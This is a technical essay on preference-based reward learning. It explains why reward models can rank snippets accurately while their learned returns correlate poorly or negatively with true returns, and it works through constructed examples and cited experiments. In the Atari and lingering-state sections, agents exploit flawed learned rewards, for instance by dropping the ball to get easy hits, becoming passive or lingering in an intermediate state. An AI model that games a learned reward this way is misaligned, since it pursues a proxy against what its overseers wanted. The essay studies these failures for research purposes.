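Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every episode the same length. Knox and colleagues note that this practice is common, but know of nobody who had justified it as a remedy for the free constant. Making episodes the same length can also change the task. Ibarz and colleagues hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, so that play became one long episode. In every game except Pong, their synthetic labels included a penalty where a game had ended. In Seaquest, a submarine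 game, the agent never learned to surface, because it gained more from shooting enemies for longer than it lost from the small penalty. It scored about 500 points, while the same algorithm trained on the true reward scored 12,400. Ibarz and colleagues also blame the labels, which did not capture how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting.

### Repairs for scores across prompts

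For language models, the simplest repair is to compute the correlation within each prompt and average the results, which removes $C(x)$. With four responses per prompt, the individual correlations are very noisy, and a correlation is undefined when all four responses have the same human rating, as they did for 57 of the 378 HelpSteer prompts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used. The average also doesn't show whether scores are comparable across prompts, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to pick training data from a large pool.

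Subtracting each prompt's average score also removes useful information along with the arbitrary constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the responses to all 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The order within every prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

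*Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty during training, proportional to $(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-))^2$ for the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty is meant to make several reward models comparable, because the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own constants. It pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible. If it brought these averages all the way to zero in the example with two prompts, the learned scores would be −0.5 and 0.5 for each prompt. The pooled coefficient would rise from −0.92 to 0.16, which is still weak.

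Comparing responses to different prompts would determine the constants, just as comparing snippets of different lengths does for episodes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to one prompt. It also shows that, under simple assumptions about how scores vary, responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than responses to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable. A human labeller may still struggle to decide whether a good poem is better than a correct proof.

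Absolute ratings avoid that question because each response has its own label. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took 186,000 responses from real conversations and had a language model rate, on four levels, how satisfied each user seemed in their next message. They then trained a reward model to predict the level. Such labels are scarce and noisy. About 82% of follow-up messages contained no clear feedback, and some users complained about correct refusals. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the larger version of this model on HelpSteer, the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, which is within the range for the six other reward models, three of which had learned from pairs alone.

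Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got a clearer benefit by changing only the training target. They trained pairs of otherwise identical models on human ratings. One model in each pair was trained to match both the average rating of each prompt's responses and the differences between their ratings, and the other to match only the differences. At the larger of two sizes, the first kind selected responses rated 0.12 points higher, with an advantage in all five seeds. Its pairwise accuracy within prompts was slightly lower, 75.3% against 76.1%, so choosing between the two by that measure would have favored the model that was worse at selecting responses.

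## Small errors that add up over a trajectory

When all trajectories have the same length, the undetermined constant adds the same amount to every learned return and can't change their order. The returns can still be in the wrong order if the model repeats an error in every snippet of a trajectory, even if the error is too small to matter in any one snippet.

For example, a warehouse robot might earn points for deliveries and lose a few for motor wear from rough driving. The number of deliveries varies between snippets, but a robot that drives roughly does so for the whole episode. The reward model might score deliveries correctly but give rough driving a small bonus instead of a small penalty.

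### Right on snippets, reversed on totals

A constructed model makes this precise. Let $u$ be the part of a snippet's true return that stays the same throughout a trajectory, and $e$ the part that varies from snippet to snippet. Both are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 0.1 for $u$ and 1 for $e$. The learned reward has the wrong sign for $u$:

$$x = u + e, \qquad y = -u + e$$

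The covariance of the true snippet return $x$ and the learned one $y$ is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, and each has a variance of 1.1, so their correlation is $0.9 / 1.1 \approx 0.82$.

To find the snippet accuracy, take one snippet from each of two trajectories. The model orders them correctly if the difference in $x$ and the difference in $y$ have the same sign. These differences also have a correlation of 0.82. For two normal quantities with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, Xu and colleagues give the probability that both are positive as $\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho\right)$. The probability that both are negative is the same, so

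$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \approx 80\%$$

This agrees with the formula for Kendall's tau in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009), $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$, which equals twice the accuracy minus one.

Over $n$ snippets, $u$ contributes $nu$ to the true return and $-nu$ to the learned one. The variance of $nu$ is $0.1n^2$, while the variance of the sum of $n$ independent values of $e$ is only $n$. The correlation between the totals is therefore

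$$\frac{n - 0.1n^2}{n + 0.1n^2} = \frac{1 - 0.1n}{1 + 0.1n}$$

| Snippets added up | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | −0.33 | 39% |
| 40 | −0.60 | 30% |

The correlation changes sign at 10 snippets, where the two parts have equal variance. Outliers don't cause this, since Spearman's coefficient over 40 snippets is −0.58, almost the same as Pearson's.

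In a single snippet, the persistent part $u$ has a standard deviation of 0.32 and the varying part $e$ has a standard deviation of 1. Over 40 snippets, the standard deviation of the persistent part grows 40-fold, to 12.6. That of the varying part grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{40}$, to 6.3, because high and low values partly cancel out.

Errors that are independent across snippets cancel in the same way. Suppose a different model has the right sign for $u$ but adds a random error with variance 1 to every snippet. Its correlation with the true return is 0.72 for single snippets and 0.91 over 40 snippets. Such errors make a model look worse on snippets than it is on trajectories, so they can't explain a reversal.

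The model with the wrong sign for $u$ would also rank every pair of snippets from the same trajectory correctly, because both snippets have the same $u$. This is another case of Simpson's paradox, with each trajectory as a group.

The persistent error can be much smaller and still do harm. Let the learned snippet return be $bu + e$, so that $b = 1$ is the true reward and $b = -1$ is the model above:

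| $b$ | Snippet accuracy | Correlation over 40 snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0 | 90% | 0.45 |
| −0.25 | 88% | 0 |
| −1 | 80% | −0.60 |

Snippet accuracy differs by less than three percentage points between a model that ignores $u$ and a model whose totals are useless. Few experimenters would notice such a difference, especially with a few hundred test pairs.

### Why this needs labels from the snippets themselves

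The 80% accuracy assumes that each label reflects the snippet's own true return, as the synthetic oracle's labels do. If snippets inherit their labels from whole trajectories, as in T-REX, the same model does worse than guessing. With 40 snippets per trajectory, the covariance between a snippet's learned return and the true return of its trajectory is $-0.1 \times 40 + 1 = -3$. The correlation is

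$$\frac{-3}{\sqrt{1.1 \times 200}} \approx -0.20$$

which gives an accuracy of about 44%. The true reward would score 61% on these labels, so training would tend to correct the sign of $u$.

If all trajectories have the same length and consist of the same number of snippets, the covariance between learned and true returns is the sum of the covariances between each snippet's learned return and the true return of its whole trajectory. If that sum is negative, the average of the snippet covariances must be negative too. A model can still exceed 50% accuracy on labels that snippets inherit from their trajectories if episodes differ in length, if a rule controls where snippets start, or if a few extreme values dominate the covariance.

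The Procgen team mostly used inherited labels, so something else must explain why their reward models had decent accuracy but negative correlations. The missing penalties in Fruitbot are an exception, because they were still missing after the team switched to true snippet labels. An agent that keeps hitting objects gets too high a learned reward throughout the episode, and this error can add up just as the robot's bonus for rough driving does.

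An experimenter who knows the true reward can test for a persistent error by summing the learned and true rewards over increasingly long stretches, as in the first table above. If all stretches in each comparison have the same length and the correlation between the sums still falls steadily and then turns negative, the undetermined constant can't be the cause.

Training on longer snippets penalizes a persistent error more. A model with the wrong sign for $u$ gets 80% of single snippets right but only half of the stretches ten times as long. But each label then covers more steps and gives less information about any one of them.

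A model can also cause problems when it is used on shorter snippets than it was trained on. In an experiment on ten simulated robot tasks, *PAWS* (2026) used 500 comparisons of 64-step snippets to train a model to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average one. Policies trained with this model succeeded less often each time the researchers shortened the snippets used in policy training. The model estimated advantages rather than rewards, but the result is another reason to test a model at the length at which it will be used.

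### Comparisons lose the sizes of rewards

A persistent error can also arise because the model learns which events are better but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing rewards of 10 and 100. To learn the difference, the model needs pairs that link the small and large rewards through intermediate ones.

In a constructed game, small rewards are worth 1 point and rare ones 100, but the model has learned values of 1 and 2. Three trajectories of equal length then have these returns:

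| Trajectory | Small rewards | Rare rewards | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 120 | 22 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 205 | 9 |

The learned returns are in exactly the reverse order of the true returns, with a Pearson correlation of −0.93. Yet if each snippet contains at most one reward, the model correctly orders every pair of snippets with different true returns, because it ranks a rare reward above a small one and a small one above no reward.

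Comparing a snippet that has three small rewards with one that has a single rare reward would expose the error, because the model gives the first 3 points and the second only 2. But such comparisons give only a lower limit on the rare reward's value. If no snippet has more than five small rewards, the labels can show that a rare reward is worth more than five small ones, but not that it is worth a hundred.

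The loss does little to widen the learned gap between two snippets once that gap is large. With the 10% allowance for random answers, raising the gap from 5 to 99 lowers the loss on a correctly ordered pair by only 0.006. A penalty on large outputs can easily outweigh that.

A labeller who makes mistakes can provide more information about the sizes of rewards than one who doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better snippet 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between snippets of any length, determine the reward of every step that can occur. If the labels are always correct, they reveal only the order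 of the returns. In some environments this order still determines the rewards up to a common scale, while in others the sizes of the rewards can change freely as long as their order and the position of zero stay the same.

Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends on infinite data and on mistakes that follow the assumed pattern exactly. It offers little practical help with large rewards because mistakes become too rare. At a gap of 10, the Bradley–Terry model predicts one mistake in about 22,000 answers, so distinguishing that gap from one of 99 would take an enormous number of labels. The synthetic oracle makes no mistakes, so its labels lack even the information that mistakes could provide about smaller gaps.

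One apparent remedy is to ask people how much better one snippet is than another, but noise in their answers can be a drawback. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that, for two items with noisy graded comparisons, reducing each answer to a simple choice can recover the correct order faster, because it discards more noise than useful information. That is a good argument for simple choices if the goal is to rank the compared items. It doesn't solve the problem in the table, where the snippets are already in the right order and the totals depend on the missing sizes.

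### Evidence that learned rewards are too flat

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports this loss of size in simulated robot tasks. In a task where a robot arm unplugs a peg, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05, but a standard model trained on comparisons gave most steps a reward of around 0.4 to 0.5. Within a snippet, the model's rewards were almost flat, even where the true reward rose sharply.

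The loss pushes two snippets apart less and less as the preferred one's total rises above the other's. The gradient on each step's reward is 0.12 when the totals differ by 2 and 0.007 when they differ by 5. Gao and colleagues overstate this slightly in their explanation when they say the loss stops separating the snippets once the preferred one has the higher total. But their main point holds, since the model can satisfy most labels by spreading a small advantage over all the steps of the better snippet.

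Their remedy gives more weight to steps that resemble a single expert demonstration. On the peg task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned and true reward distributions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 4.46 to 0.48. With 200 comparisons, the success rate of the resulting policies rose from 28% to 63%. On a lever-pulling task, however, the standard model already reached 95%, and the new method reached 98%, so flat rewards are evidently good enough for some tasks. The improvement on the others also came partly from the demonstration, which provides information that the comparisons don't.

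### Rare rewards and tied labels

When rewards are rare, most pairs of snippets tie. If 5% of snippets contain a reward, all of the same size, one snippet is better than the other in only $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$ of pairs. At that rate, about 650 of the 6,800 labels in the largest runs of Ibarz and colleagues would show the model what a reward looks like. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) makes the related criticism that summed reward treats all snippets that miss the goal as equally good, however much each contributes towards reaching it.

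Labelling ties 0.5 strongly discourages large errors, such as the time-only model's slope, but only weakly discourages small ones. In a constructed example, the model gives each empty snippet of trajectory A 0.1 more than each empty snippet of trajectory B. This raises the loss on a tied pair from 0.693 to 0.694. Over 40 snippets, this error gives A a 4-point advantage. If B collects the only reward in either trajectory, and the model values it at 3, A still has the higher learned return. Yet the model correctly orders every pair of snippets whose true returns differ.

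Experimenters who leave out ties lose this weak correction. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment will change, compared leaving ties out with labelling them 0.5. The choice made small and inconsistent differences, mostly within the margin of error, in a maze, a sliding puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban. But that experiment measured prediction error rather than total reward, so it doesn't show whether ties matter when small errors add up.

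### Atari models that fit better over longer stretches

Errors don't always accumulate. In the scatter plots of Ibarz and colleagues, the reward learned from synthetic labels generally matched the true reward well, and the match was better over 1,000 steps (40 snippets) than over 25 steps. For the constructed model with the wrong sign for $u$, the correlation with the true reward would have fallen from 0.82 over 25 steps to −0.60 over 1,000.

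Timing errors could explain part of this improvement. If a model gives each reward 10 steps late, 40% of the rewards fall into the next 25-step snippet, but only 1% fall outside a 1,000-step stretch. The error therefore hardly affects the long totals, though an agent may be able to exploit it by collecting the learned reward without earning the points.

The plots are a somewhat favourable selection, because for the synthetic labels the team showed its most successful training run for each game. It also reported no correlation coefficients. Still, the plots show that persistent errors need not dominate when labels come from the snippets' own rewards.

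Enduro is the clearest example of a model that looks poor on snippets but good on totals. The team judged how well each model fitted its labels by comparing its loss with the minimum possible loss. A tied pair contributes at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while a pair with a clear winner can contribute almost nothing, so the minimum depends on the share of ties. The loss was close to the minimum in Beam Rider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, 50% to 100% above it in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times the minimum in Enduro.

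In Enduro, the learned reward followed the game score closely, especially over long stretches, because the model detected large events such as crashes even though it missed many one-point differences. The agent trained with this reward scored about 1,200, which beat the human demonstrations but was below the 1,930 that the same algorithm scored with the true reward.

The ratio of four may also make the fit look worse than it was. In a hypothetical game where 5% of pairs are ties, the lower limit on the loss is about 0.035, and a loss four times as high is only 0.14. In another with 50% ties, the limit is 0.35, and a loss 50% above it is 0.52. The second loss is further above its limit, by 0.17 against 0.10, although its ratio is much smaller. The difference from the limit is therefore a better measure than the ratio when the share of ties varies.

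Fitting the snippets well did not guarantee a good agent either. In Breakout, where the loss stayed close to its limit, the agent scored 85 with the learned reward and 310 with the true one. Breakout scores depend heavily on whether the agent learns to send the ball behind the wall, so the reward model may not be the main reason for the gap.

A small change to the constructed model gives a result like Enduro's. If the learned reward contains $u$ with the correct sign but replaces $e$ with unrelated noise of the same variance, the snippet correlation is $0.1 / 1.1 \approx 0.09$ and the accuracy is 53%, barely better than guessing. But the correlation between totals over 40 snippets is $4 / 5 = 0.8$. An experimenter who chose between models by snippet accuracy would choose the original model over this one, because its accuracy is 80%, even though its totals correlate negatively with the true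 totals.

### Accurate rankings of trajectories, poor rewards for steps

A reward model can judge whole trajectories accurately without giving a useful reward at each step. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan et al., 2026) trains a model to estimate from camera images how much of a task a robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's reward at each step is the change in this estimate, plus 1 from the environment if the robot completes the task.

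The team started from a model trained on successful runs, in which an image halfway through a run counts as 50% progress, and continued training it in several ways. One version also learned to tell successful trajectories from failed ones. Another learned from comparisons between moments of the same trajectory. If a robot drops a cup, for example, the model must rate its progress lower after the drop than before. Both versions used the same extra trajectories.

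The version that compared whole trajectories became very good at it. On new trajectories, it picked the successful one in 95.0% of pairs, averaged over ten tasks, and in 98.3% on the four tasks that the team used to train policies. But its rewards were no more helpful than those of the version without these comparisons:

| Additional training | Average success during policy training | Success at the end |
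|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Time labels and whole trajectories | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Time labels and moments within a trajectory | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| Moments within a trajectory only | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| No learned reward | 14.9% | 27.1% |

The 98.3% accuracy was measured on the output that compares two trajectories directly, while the reward comes from another output of the same network, which estimates progress. So the experiment shows that training a network to rank trajectories can leave its step-by-step reward no better than before. It doesn't show that a reward with 98.3% accuracy produced poor policies.

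The errors in this reward also behave differently from those of the warehouse robot, because the reward is a difference between successive estimates. With $p_t$ for the estimate at step $t$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count slightly less, the learned part of the return over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t(\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t) = \gamma^T p_T - p_0$$

All the estimates between the first and the last cancel. Nie and colleagues set the last one to zero, which leaves only $-p_0$. Errors therefore can't add up over the trajectory, but they can still mislead the policy while it is learning, for example by rewarding it for dropping a cup. A correlation between discounted totals would not reveal this, because the learned part of the total is the same for all trajectories with the same starting estimate.

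The version trained only on moments within a trajectory shows again that correct order is not enough. When a robot lost progress and didn't recover it, this version scored the later moment lower than the earlier one in 58.9% of comparisons, the highest share of any version. But its estimates varied by only 0.002 on average within a trajectory, compared with 0.51 for the version that also had time labels. In one failed run, it got 15 of 16 comparisons right with estimates that all lay between 0.0013 and 0.0036. These differences are almost negligible next to a reward of 1 for success, so the policy should have done about as well as with no learned reward. Its average success was lower, 8.3% against 14.9%, but that difference is within the variation between the five training runs.

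## Labellers who judge something other than summed reward

People sometimes prefer the snippet that contains less reward. Knox and colleagues give the example of two driving snippets. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the snippet ends before it crashes. In the other, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the reward, so the first snippet has the higher total, but most people would probably still prefer the second. A reward model trained on such labels can agree with people on every pair and still give lower totals to trajectories with higher true returns.

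### Partial return and regret

The usual loss assumes that people compare the summed true reward $R(\sigma)$ of each snippet, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far a snippet falls short of the best play available. The value $V^*(s)$ of a state $s$ is the average total reward that the best policy collects from there on. $Q^*(s, a)$ is the same total if the agent first takes action $a$ and plays perfectly afterwards. The difference is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$, which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. Then

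$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t), \qquad P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

If every action has a certain outcome, the values of all the states between the start $s_0$ and the end $s_T$ cancel:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_T)\big)$$

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that labellers will split evenly between them. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

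### Which model fits human choices

Knox and colleagues tested both models on the delivery task from the section on constants. They recruited people online, taught them the rewards as dollar amounts, let them practise, and showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of snippets. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

On preferences held out from fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the partial return model 0.62, while guessing 50% every time gives 0.69. The regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, and the partial return model about 54%. These probabilities are low partly because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still depended on how much each snippet had improved the vehicle's position,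 with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.3.

The regret model helped most when labels were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 human preferences, it led to a near-optimal policy more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. The experiment used one small grid world whose rewards the participants knew, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

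### What the reward model learns from regret

Fitting the usual loss to regret-based labels produces the optimal advantage function instead of the intended reward function. Minimising the loss finds a number for each step such that the sums explain the preferences, and sums of the optimal advantage explain regret-based preferences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) work out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

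Over a complete episode with certain outcomes, the value of the final state is 0, so the learned return is

$$\hat R(\tau) = \sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t) = R(\tau) - V^*(s_0)$$

This is the true return minus the best return possible from the start. If all episodes start in the same state, the model subtracts the same number from each, and the correlation is 1. If they start in different states, the covariance with the true return is

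$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat R, R) = \operatorname{Var}(R) - \operatorname{Cov}(V^*(s_0), R)$$

which is negative when the best possible return rises faster than the return the agents achieve. In this constructed example, each episode takes place on a different level:

| Level | Best possible return | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| C | 20 | 12 | −8 |

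The model's Pearson correlation with the true reward is −0.99. But a labeller who judges by regret prefers A to B and B to C, and the model ranks them in the same order, so its accuracy on those labels is 100%. Computing the correlation separately for each starting state removes the problem. The Procgen team's demonstrations also came from different levels, but their labels were based on total reward in the game, so regret can't explain the team's results.

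Luck can also weaken the correlation, because regret depends on the decision and not on its outcome. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so its advantage is 0 and the safe option's is −0.5. If the learned reward equals these advantages, it correctly favours the gamble, but its correlation with the true reward is only 0.03 over equal numbers of wins, losses and safe choices.

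Error-free labels based on partial return would be less useful here, because they show only the order of the outcomes. They would be the same if a win were worth only 9 points, which would make the gamble a bad idea. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based labels is always enough to identify the best policies.

### When mistaking advantage for reward does harm

A negative correlation of this kind need not hurt the policy. When the learned reward is exactly the optimal advantage, the best action in every state earns 0 and any other action earns a negative reward. An agent that maximises the total therefore chooses the same actions as it would under the true reward. In the table, it would aim for a learned return of 0 on every level, which corresponds to true returns of 2, 10 and 20. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites the same result as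 a reason the usual method can still recover the best policy.

Training may even go faster, because the reward at each step already shows whether the action was right. In 100 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues estimated the advantage from 100,000 simulated comparisons. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, needed less experience to learn from this estimate than from the true reward.

The guarantee no longer holds if the estimate gives the best action in some state a little more or less than 0. The agent's behavior then depends on the total learned reward around each loop, a series of steps that returns the agent to where it began. If any loop has a positive total, the agent can circle forever and has no reason to finish. If every loop has a negative total, it will end the episode even when it ought to continue.

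The 2023 experiments tested this by comparing two agents in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. One agent maximised the estimate as a reward, and the other took the action with the highest estimated advantage. They performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. Adding waiting steps with a reward of 0 after the end of an episode, as in the section on constants, moved the best action's estimate closer to 0 but did not fully correct it. All the labels were simulated to follow the regret model. Real labels fit that model only loosely, so they could cause other errors.

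### Labellers who guess what happens next

Interpreting labels as judgements of regret also assumes that the labeller knows the best way to act. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A labeller who wrongly believes the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right will prefer a snippet in which it moves left. If the learning algorithm treats this label as a correct judgement of regret, it infers a large reward on the left.

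Marklund and Van Roy suggest that people compare the bootstrapped return, $R(\sigma) + V(s_T)$, where $V$ is the labeller's own estimate of the reward still to come. An algorithm that learns $r$ and $V$ as separate functions can attribute a labeller's mistaken beliefs to $V$ rather than to the reward. They prove that, under two assumptions about how a person's preferences relate to each other, the recovered reward matches what the person wants in the long run, even if the person's beliefs are wrong.

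In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) require less of the labeller, who only has to guess how the agent on screen would continue. Shorter snippets make the judgement depend more on this guess, but longer ones allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time. In a simulated running task, the best snippet length increased with the amount of footage. The team simulated the labels, using what actually happened next as the guess, so the experiments don't test whether people judge this way. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge a language model's unfinished reasoning by how they expect it to continue, and that a more pessimistic expectation can reverse their preference.

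Such guesses can do far more damage than the results on advantage suggest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an agent that spends most of its time in a common state, which it has at most a small chance of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it passes through an intermediate state where it loses 1 point, reaches a goal worth many points, and returns to the common state.

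Suppose, as constructed numbers, that the goal is worth 100 points and the chance of leaving is 1% per step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points. Labellers know that the intermediate state leads to the goal, and from their labels the model learns that it is worth 5 points:

| Behaviour over 102 steps | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a round | 99 | 105 |
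| Stay in the intermediate state | −102 | 510 |

An agent trained on this reward stays where it is and gets the worst possible true return, because the model rewards the value of the current state at every step. Optimal advantage would not cause this, because it rewards a move only for the change in value, and staying put would lose points. A reward model that sees only the current state can't reward the change in value, because its input doesn't include the previous state.

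Marklund and colleagues prove that the usual method learns exactly the value plus a constant if the reward depends only on the state, labellers judge by bootstrapped return with correct values, and each comparison shows two single steps from the same state. With longer snippets, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. This does damage only if the task has a valuable state where the agent can linger and a rewarding state that it can't visit often.

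### Human labels in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues replaced the synthetic oracle with paid contractors in some of their Atari runs. The contractors had no experience with reinforcement learning and were told to judge only the outcome visible in each snippet. In most games the agents scored about as well as with synthetic labels, and in Beam Rider they did better. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong they did clearly worse, and the learned reward did not align with the game score.

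In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers punished deaths, which cost no points in the game, and the agent became passive. In Breakout and Pong, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile because it gave the agent an easy hit when play restarted. This resembles the agent that lingers in the intermediate state, since hitting the ball is a means to scoring and the agent can repeat it at will. The labellers also tried to help by favouring snippets in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, but this trapped agents in repeating the same behaviour without making progress.

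Labelling mistakes explain only part of this. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. When the team added random errors to synthetic labels at those rates, performance fell slightly in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the more likely cause is therefore what the labellers chose to reward.

Reward models trained on human labels could also look worse when judged over short clips than over longer stretches of play. In Q\*bert, the model missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it matched the score well over 1,000 steps. The plots for human labels show only one run per game, so they are little help in judging how much such results vary.

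### Is the model wrong, or the score?

Ibarz and colleagues judged the learned reward by plotting it against the game score. For Montezuma's Revenge, that standard is debatable. A labeller who punishes deaths may simply want the character to survive, and a model that learns this has learned correctly. On a real task, the labellers' wishes are usually what matters, and a poor correlation with a convenient score may only show that the score is a bad measure of what they want.

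But the agents' behaviour suggests that these models also failed by the labellers' own standard. It is very unlikely that labellers who rewarded hitting the ball wanted the agent to drop it on purpose, or that those who punished deaths wanted it to do nothing.

An experimenter can check whether the learned reward or the score is at fault by showing labellers complete episodes that start in the same state. If outcomes are certain, partial return and regret rank these episodes the same way, because the starting value is the same and there is no later reward to estimate. If people prefer the higher-scoring episodes, the learned reward is at fault, but if they consistently prefer the lower-scoring ones, the score is the wrong standard.

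*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories because, it argues, simulated labels based on the summed reward of snippets don't match human judgements. The same objection applies to the synthetic oracle, so its good results show how well the method works if people add up rewards.

### Changing how labellers judge

Experimenters can also try to make people judge the way the loss assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this on the delivery task, comparing each group with a control group:

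| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number for each snippet | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train on one task, label another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Showing labellers the number requires the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept. Researchers can change the question without knowing the true reward. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards partial return. The contractors in the Atari experiments had similar instructions and still favoured behaviour that earned no points, so wording alone may not be enough.

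Labels that fit the assumed model better did not always produce a better reward. People trained to judge by partial return followed it more closely than the control group, but the rewards learned from their labels led to worse policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out, such as a constant added to the reward at each step.

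## Features that match the reward only in the training data

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even from perfect labels. If an irrelevant feature correlates with the true reward throughout the training data, the model may learn to reward that feature instead. Held-out pairs from the same source contain the same correlation, so accuracy on them stays high. The mistake appears only when the model scores trajectories of a different kind. Researchers call this difference between training and later data a distribution shift.

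Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a coincidence in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot arm had to pull the larger of two cubes, and during training the larger cube was always red and the smaller one blue. A standard reward model trained on camera images ordered 100% of the test pairs correctly. When the researchers swapped the colours, it ordered only 5.3% correctly, because it had learned to reward pulling the red cube.

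The swap did less damage to a model that received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. It still ordered 87% of the pairs correctly, presumably because colour stands out less in such a description.

### The spoon that passes the mouth

The misleading feature can also be very similar to the right one. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. The true reward includes a penalty for the distance between the spoon and the mouth, $-|d|$, where $d$ is how far the spoon is in front of the mouth and is negative when the spoon is behind the head. The learned reward followed $-d$ instead.

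While the spoon is in front of the face, $-|d|$ and $-d$ are equal, so no comparison can distinguish them. Once the spoon passes the mouth, $-|d|$ falls while $-d$ keeps rising. Few if any of the training trajectories went behind the head, so the model had almost no evidence against using the signed distance $d$.

In a constructed version, the spoon stays at one distance throughout each trajectory, and the reward depends on nothing else:

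| Trajectory | Position of the spoon | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 cm in front | −20 | −20 |
| B | 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| C | 2 cm in front | −2 | −2 |
| D | 15 cm behind | −15 | 15 |
| E | 30 cm behind | −30 | 30 |

On trajectories A to C, the model's accuracy is 100% and its Pearson correlation with the true reward is 1. Over all five trajectories, the accuracy is 40% and the correlation is −0.50.

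Tien's team tested on all pairs of 60 trajectories. One test trajectory that went behind the head would barely lower the accuracy, because each trajectory belongs to only 3.3% of the pairs.

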